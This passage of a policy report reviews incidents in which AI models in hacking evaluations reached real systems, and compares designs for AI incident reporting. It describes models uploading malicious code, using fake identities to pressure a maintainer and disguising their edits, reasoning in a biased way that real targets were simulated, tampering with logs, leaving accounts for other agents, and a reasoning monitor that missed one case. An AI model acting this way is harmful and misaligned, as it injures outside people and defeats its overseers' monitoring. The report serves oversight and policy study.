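OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

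Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the models' activity had gone undetected for up to three months. No journalist had heard of it either, so the OECD's monitor could not have found it. The public learned of these cases because one company's disclosure led a competitor to check its own records. This is good evidence for sharing incident reports among developers, which happened here through a public blog post rather than a confidential channel.

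The first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff found it in August, before METR began its investigation, when they were gathering transcripts for METR and noticed a set of test runs that the search had overlooked. They then ran a much broader search, starting with about 481 million transcripts and using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

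Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. On 30 July it said the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently taken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

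The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which the researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them. The models responded differently:

- **Claude Mythos 5** had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
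- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
- **An internal research model** had stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. In most of the replays it kept going.

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. By September, it thought the decision might have been luck. Anyone who read only the July post would get a more reassuring account of both the cause and the trend.

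Anthropic has given METR wider access than OpenAI did. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

Meta and Google disclosed their cases in August and September. Meta described its case as an issue in an outside company's hacking test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. According to NBC News, Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. In at least two of the four developers' cases, an outside company had built or run the test. This makes reporting harder because each party may hold only part of the record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes new requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards.

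### The British test

The UK AISI's case was more unusual because the institute ran the test itself. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran hacking challenges 122 times on seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access, and the developers' filters against dangerous hacking were off. In ten of the runs, models acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

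In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model treated the project as a way into the practice network, without good evidence that it was one. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no sign of real-world harm.

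The institute's security staff noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it started, when a general monitoring system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the tests as they ran. A member of the public had been suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for such material.

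Before publishing its report on 4 August, UK AISI told GitHub, which helped it remove what the models had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also approached other affected parties and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. The report does not mention the Network, and there is no public sign that the institute told the other members before everyone else, though it may have done so privately.

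An early warning would have been useful to the other members. The institute says open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests, so another institute could have been running a similar one that week. The delay was only seven days, though, and the other members could read a detailed public account from 4 August.

That account openly describes the institute's own mistakes. The institute had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the models to stay off the open internet or leave real people alone. Some challenges also had instructions that mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with such instructions.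 These errors don't explain all the misbehavior, because in some runs the model misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

The institute found that a model had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents had discovered and used the accounts it left behind. OpenAI's agents had done much the same on DSEwiki and in the company's software store. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases. Together, these cases give developers good reason to check any place where their agents can leave notes, even if each agent is supposed to work alone.

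### Replaying the attack

In August the institute could not say how far Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people, so it recreated the situation to try to find out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published the results on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A model working on a very long task can't process the whole record at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another AI model simulated the websites and tools, so nothing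 reached the real internet. They ran 225 trials for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of information.

With about four additions giving evidence that a real person would suffer, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in every trial, either preparing an attack or carrying one out. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in most trials, but it still continued in 3 of 25.

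Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Mythos 5.1, also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that doing so would hurt real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never did this. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

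Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, such as treating the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as proof of a trap. Sometimes the model argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 making the same argument in its own case. All the invalid arguments supported carrying on, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning rather than a lack of ability.

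They then tested eight models on 100 new simulated challenges to see whether the behaviour occurred in other situations. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and its most common stated reason for not doing so.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
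| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes some of the low scores less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mainly because it predicted that it would fail, so a more capable model that made the decision the same way might attack and succeed. Opus 4.8 reached a limit on how much work it could do in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with a higher limit.

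These results are hard to interpret mainly because the test environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still want evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because in July Mythos 5 wrongly stated that its targets were simulated. They also note that OpenAI has found models reasoning this way in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real.

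Newer Anthropic models more often suspect that somebody is testing their alignment, and a model that suspects this tends not to attack. The fall from 60% to almost nothing could therefore mean that Anthropic's training has improved, or that its models have become better at recognising tests.

### Anthropic's view of the same case

Anthropic published its analysis on the same day. The two organisations had discussed their findings and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine runs and affected real people and organisations. It describes the model's conduct as a severe form of dishonesty. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions in the four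 earlier cases, but it could not say the same about this one.

Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded in its own test, according to XenoSpectrum. It also examined the eight other runs and found that in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test. Both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped its successors do better, while the institute would not rule out that they had recognised the test.

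They also have different evidence about where the biased reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no access to information about the training. In September, Anthropic reported finding examples of biased reasoning in its own training records but no increase as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly encourage it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

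Anthropic is the better placed of the two to answer this question, but its own training methods are in doubt. An outsider with access to the training data could answer it more convincingly than either of them. The institute is giving METR the transcripts and other access for an independent review, which should also address the problem that the institute has been investigating a test it designed.

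### What regulators and the OECD received

No report filed under the AI Act or a state law on any of these cases has become public, though confidential reports may exist. In their July announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic named the companies they had contacted, but no regulators. According to Representative Casar, OpenAI's August reply to Congress named no regulators either.

The legal case for reporting is stronger for some incidents than for others. Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the EU's rules required a report on the Hugging Face incident. Of Anthropic's cases, the one involving Opus 4.7 comes closest to the harms listed in Article 3(49), because the model copied a real company's user data and deleted records. In California, the attempts by OpenAI's agents to tamper with logs might be reportable as deception of their developer if they also materially increased catastrophic risk.

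The British case fits the reporting laws least well. The institute found no resulting harm, which probably rules out a report under the AI Act. California's rule covers a model that deceives its own developer, but Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer programmer. Neither law requires the institute to report anything, because it is a government tester and not a provider. The public heard about the case because the institute chose to publish it, saying that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

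The OECD's monitor recorded the cases only after they had reached the news, and it mixed them together. One entry, labelled an incident, covers both Hugging Face and the German wiki. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), a post on the OECD's website, links incidents involving Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google to a single entry dated 8 October. That is weeks after the companies' disclosures, so it is presumably the date of a later news story rather than of any break-in. On its own, the British case would arguably be a hazard under the OECD's definitions because nobody suffered harm, but an entry that covers several companies' cases can have only one label.

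Régis and colleagues published the post on 4 December and give their own views, not the OECD's. They argue that governments can't wait for reliable estimates of how likely or severe AI failures will be. Such estimates are hard to make because there is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict their behaviour in use. They recommend making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt. The British case supports this, since a careful maintainer stopped an attack that the model's training had failed to prevent.

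But some of the uncertainty comes from poor reporting and could be reduced. The UK AISI disclosed that models misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006. These rates aren't comparable, because the models in the UK tests had internet access by design and most of those in Anthropic's presumably did not. Still, a risk estimate needs figures like these, and only the organisations that ran the tests could have supplied them.

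The post also says the agents escaped their testing environments. That is true of OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown flaw to get out, but Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and the UK AISI stresses that its case involved no escape. A government trying to prevent escapes might fund stronger barriers, but these would not have helped in a test that deliberately allowed internet access.

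### What each kind of account contains

The accounts differ most in how much they reveal about causes and whether anybody corrects them later.

| | Cause | Model version | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Detailed, but the company sets the scope | Released models named; internal ones only described | Anthropic replaced its explanation after six weeks; OpenAI added accounts and clarified which model was involved |
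| UK AISI's reports | The institute's own errors, then experiments on the model's reasoning | Named, with the number of runs for each | The October study filled in what the August report had left open |
| OECD monitor entries | A short summary of news stories | Often missing | No routine revision when a company changes its account |

Same-day news stories can be fairly precise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the 19 actions, the open internet access and the disabled filters, and noted that the institute did not yet know what the model had understood. Much of this detail is lost when software condenses the coverage into a database entry. The monitor also writes each description only once, so one based on Anthropic's July post would still give a misconfiguration as the cause, even though Anthropic has since decided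 that its models were also at fault.

Company reports are the most informative about causes, but outsiders can rarely tell what a company has left out. METR could do so for Anthropic in October, when it published a review of the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But examples missing from the public version of the company's risk report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

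Anthropic had already tested in September whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents, and published the results. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A company that relied on that monitor would not have known there was an incident to report.

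## Proposals for joining the channels

The hypothetical agent that switched off its own logging is a hard case for every existing channel because only the developer knows what happened and nobody was hurt. A joined-up system would have to get the facts from the company to someone who can understand them, then pass the lesson on to other developers and governments.

Companies sometimes report such incidents unprompted. According to Hoefer, Anthropic told the US government about the 20 visa applications that its model had filed. But there was an obvious office to tell in that case because the model had reached a government website, whereas the logging agent acted only inside the company.

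### Seven choices

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, published in November 2025, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and dams. They identify seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The last column of the table applies these choices to the logging agent.

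| Choice | Options | What would suit the logging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Learning, since there is no harm to answer for |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, staff, governments | The company or its engineers, to a body that can interpret logs |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety |
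| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Near miss, or hazard if the agent could not have caused harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Disputed |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, so that the recipient can ask questions |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing with other developers |

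Wei and Heim find that few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Engineers will report incidents less freely to an agency that can fine their employer. A government that wants both goals may therefore need two systems.

The fourth choice matters most for the logging agent. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system that collects only reports of serious harm would miss most of the evidence. Some reporting systems in nuclear power and aerospace also accept reports of hazards, which Wei and Heim define as dangerous conditions in a system that have not yet led to any event. If an AI incident reporting system also accepted hazards, the staff would not have to argue over the right label.

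### Confidential reports in aviation

The usual model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report unsafe events and hazardous situations. Their reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. The system removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

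Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude, notices in time and climbs back. No passenger saw anything, so the pilot's report may be the only way for others to learn that the display was confusing. The engineer who discovers the missing logs is in a similar position.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information that no other source had. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the protection it gives reporters, to NASA's lack of power over airlines, and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

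American railways copied the scheme, again with NASA as the recipient, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to secure wide participation.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to persuade. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need in order to learn from a failure. Trade unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship in AI would raise fears that the companies had captured their regulator.

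Two other differences seem at least as important. A pilot usually reports a personal mistake, whereas the engineer would be reporting on the employer's main product. Anonymous reports from pilots are also hard to trace because there are so many pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a description of the model might identify the company. One advantage of the small number is that a government would have to persuade only a handful of companies instead of 800.

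### Independent accident investigation

Finding the cause of a serious accident takes more than a report from someone who was there. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes the US National Transportation Safety Board, which must receive reports of all significant transport accidents, from air crashes to pipeline failures. Its investigators gather evidence, including data from flight recorders and similar devices, identify the root causes and recommend changes.

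The board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. That power belongs to regulators, such as the agency that sets safety standards for road vehicles. According to Wei and Heim, the board's lack of regulatory power makes its investigations more collaborative, and companies join in partly to get access to the findings.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. The benefit may depend on having regulators and operators who can afford to act on the findings.

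An AI version of the transport board would struggle with the logging agent, because the board starts work after a crash and here nothing has crashed. The agent also switched off the nearest thing it had to a flight recorder. Dixon and Frase suggest that AI systems could have recorders that save a "snapshot" of a model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. To be useful here, the recorder would have to run somewhere the agent could not reach. Dixon and Frase also expect companies to worry about the proprietary data a recorder would hold.

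AI investigators have no agreed methods yet, and they depend on companies for access. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of that incident, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. A less serious incident, such as a week of missing logs, would not trigger an independent investigation either.

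### What the AI proposals would catch

In a paper written at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase propose a system with three routes for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Companies and individuals could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a separate route. Dixon and Frase call the system "federated" because one authority would set minimum requirements that different agencies could adapt. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

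Their case for compulsory reporting draws on hospital data. New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system concentrated on deaths and other severe harm. But the gap is so wide that compulsion very likely explains some of it.

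The public route would miss the logging agent, since the public doesn't know about it. The compulsory route would probably miss it too, because Dixon and Frase describe an incident as an event in which somebody or something suffers harm. That leaves the voluntary route, which they think is unreliable on its own. A follow-up from CSET in January 2025 listed what every report should contain, including technical data and the circumstances of the event. Following that list would improve the company's report on the agent if it decided to send one.

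ARI, a US advocacy group, has proposed a national hub for voluntary reports, including reports of hazards that have not yet caused harm but are likely to. "Likely" is a stricter test than the OECD's "plausibly", so the logging agent might not qualify. The proposal came from a policy project run by the Federation of American Scientists, which suggests that NIST would probably manage the hub and that only government agencies would see sensitive technical details. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so its role would be close to NASA's in aviation.

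*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a larger role for the government. Developers would have to prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model and notify an agency of incidents. The agency would then help them revise their security and safety procedures. The logging agent would have needed a national security case only if internal use counts as deployment.

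Stein and colleagues say that governments know little about how people use AI. They want governments to link data on which industries use a model, how people use the resulting products, and what incidents follow. Some of the data would come through voluntary agreements. The rest would require legal powers like those that let Britain's statistics office demand data from businesses.

Such data would make the Loss of Control Observatory's counts easier to interpret by showing how much people were using agents. It would help little in the case of the logging agent, because most of it concerns models already on the market. Stein and colleagues also want agents to carry identifiers that show which developer is responsible. With these, the administrator of DSEwiki could have seen whose agents were writing on his site.

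In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from the OECD, safety institutes and frontier companies, discussed serious incidents at the Athens Roundtable, held in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, published in February 2026, makes recommendations that had notable but not unanimous support there. Companies would have to report severe incidents and could report near misses and early warnings through a voluntary channel. Under that rule alone, the company could choose whether to report the logging agent.

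A more promising recommendation would have developers of the most powerful systems document how they use models internally and let regulators see the records in confidence. A regulator could then notice that a week of logs was missing and ask why. Of the proposals, this offers the clearest way to discover the agent without waiting for the company to report it. But regulators would need staff who can understand the records. The Future Society observes that regulators have enforcement powers but lack the expertise of safety institutes, which have no such powers, and that few formal arrangements connect the two.

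Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is much less detailed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that the G20, a forum of large economies, will agree to it during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in, which the logging agent prevented. Another is that developers are "quick to report incidents".

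The announcement doesn't define an incident, name a recipient for reports or set a deadline, so for now the reporting pledge is about as loose as Action 4 of the Hiroshima Code. The UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could fill some of the gaps.

### Secrecy, deadlines and trust

Any of these systems would have to handle information that companies have good reasons to protect, because an incident report can help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Wei and Heim distinguish between security weaknesses, which are risky to publicise, and safety hazards, which others need to know about. The logging agent is mostly a safety hazard. Other developers need to know that a model removed a control to finish its task sooner, and telling them doesn't reveal the model's design or a way into anyone's servers. The exact permissions it used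 could be shared with fewer people.

The Future Society recommends an intermediary for sensitive details, modelled on cybersecurity's information-sharing centres. It would collect reports from companies and governments and pass them on in anonymous or combined form. However, Stein and colleagues warn that where governments have offered companies full confidentiality, commercial interests can conflict with public safety.

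The EU's Code lets the explanation follow the first notice, which largely answers the worry that short deadlines produce poor analysis. The US rules for federal agencies' own computer systems go further by requiring an agency to give notice of a cybersecurity incident within an hour, which would be needlessly strict for the logging agent. According to Dixon and Frase, those rules also moved the search for root causes to the end of the process so that notices could go out sooner.

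Better evidence supports the concern that legal duties discourage candour. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Firms that fear litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records. An AI company that did this would have the same gap in its logs even if no agent had contributed to it.

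Loose rules also cause problems. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

A law requiring companies to send short notices about disabled human controls could exempt them from penalties for the event itself and fine them only for hiding it. This fits the consensus Wei and Heim report, that people who disclose their own near misses should not be punished. The Future Society adds that governments should assure competing developers that sharing safety information won't break competition law.

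Governments may not trust a recipient they share with their rivals. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable doubted that countries with different institutions and attitudes to risk could build a global system. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reporting system partly solves this problem. Countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join it, and the national systems can filter reports and pass on only lessons of general use, so no government has to hand over its raw files.

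For AI, countries would first have to set up national reporting systems, and most have none. By November 2025, Wei and Heim had found only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea.

A single body could also be slower than several. American evidence on using several channels is mixed. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. But the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, and one study estimated that its systems together captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

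The US Coast Guard's National Response Center combines the two approaches. Somebody who reports a chemical spill or a rail accident contacts the centre once, and it alerts the responsible agencies. A similar service for AI could let a developer report a failure once instead of separately to California, New York and the EU, if all three agreed to accept the same report.

Even a well-designed reporting system for frontier developers would miss failures that developers cannot see. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this argument about models that anyone can download and run in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang find the worm demonstration more concerning than OpenAI's break-in. If an agent running on a user's computer switched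 off its logs, the company that built the model would probably never know. Only the user or an outside researcher could report it, which is a good reason to keep voluntary and public routes open.

### Who would receive the reports

Governments could give the job of shared recipient to the OECD or the Network, or they could create a new body.

| | OECD | The Network | A new body |
|---|---|---|---|
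| Access to evidence | News coverage; no open route for developers' reports | Members can test models, with companies' consent | Depends on what its founders agree |
| Confidentiality | Public database; no confidential fields on its form | Members handle confidential tests but have no shared rules for incident reports | Founders could set strict rules from the start |
| Membership | Mostly high-income countries, without China | Nine countries and the European Commission at its founding, without China | A few willing countries, or as many as the G20 |
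| Power to compel developers | None | None of its own, though the Commission has powers under EU law | None unless governments pass laws |

The OECD's database is public, which would deter developers from reporting their failures to it, but the OECD's definitions and common form make it well suited to helping countries write comparable reports. The Future Society proposes that international institutions provide this help and set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries.

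The Network is closer to NASA's role in aviation, because its members have technical expertise and most have no power to punish developers. An institute that learned about the logging agent could test whether other companies' models do the same thing. The Future Society wants the Network to help develop reporting standards and common protocols for sharing information between institutes. Before the Network could receive reports, its members would have to agree who may see them, and the Commission would have to keep the reports separate from its enforcement work.

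A new body could have better rules than either, but setting it up would take time and political support. In September 2026 the G20's members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Their position doesn't rule out a body that only receives reports, since it would not be a regulator, but Burnham will need agreement from the same governments.

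Singapore's proposed pilot is an easier way to begin. Interested countries and other parties could start without waiting for everyone else, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed it on 28 October at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot would cover near misses, so it could accept a report on the logging agent. EconoTimes reports that the hosts promised expert talks but set no timetable.

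The United States may have its own system running first. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is already designing the disclosure process that the White House ordered. Many frontier developers are American, so this process could become the most important one in practice. If the defence department also keeps the reports, foreign safety institutes may see very little of them.

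The Network seems the best of the three candidates for failures like the logging agent's, because its members could investigate the behaviour as well as record it. It would still depend on national or EU law to make the company report the agent.
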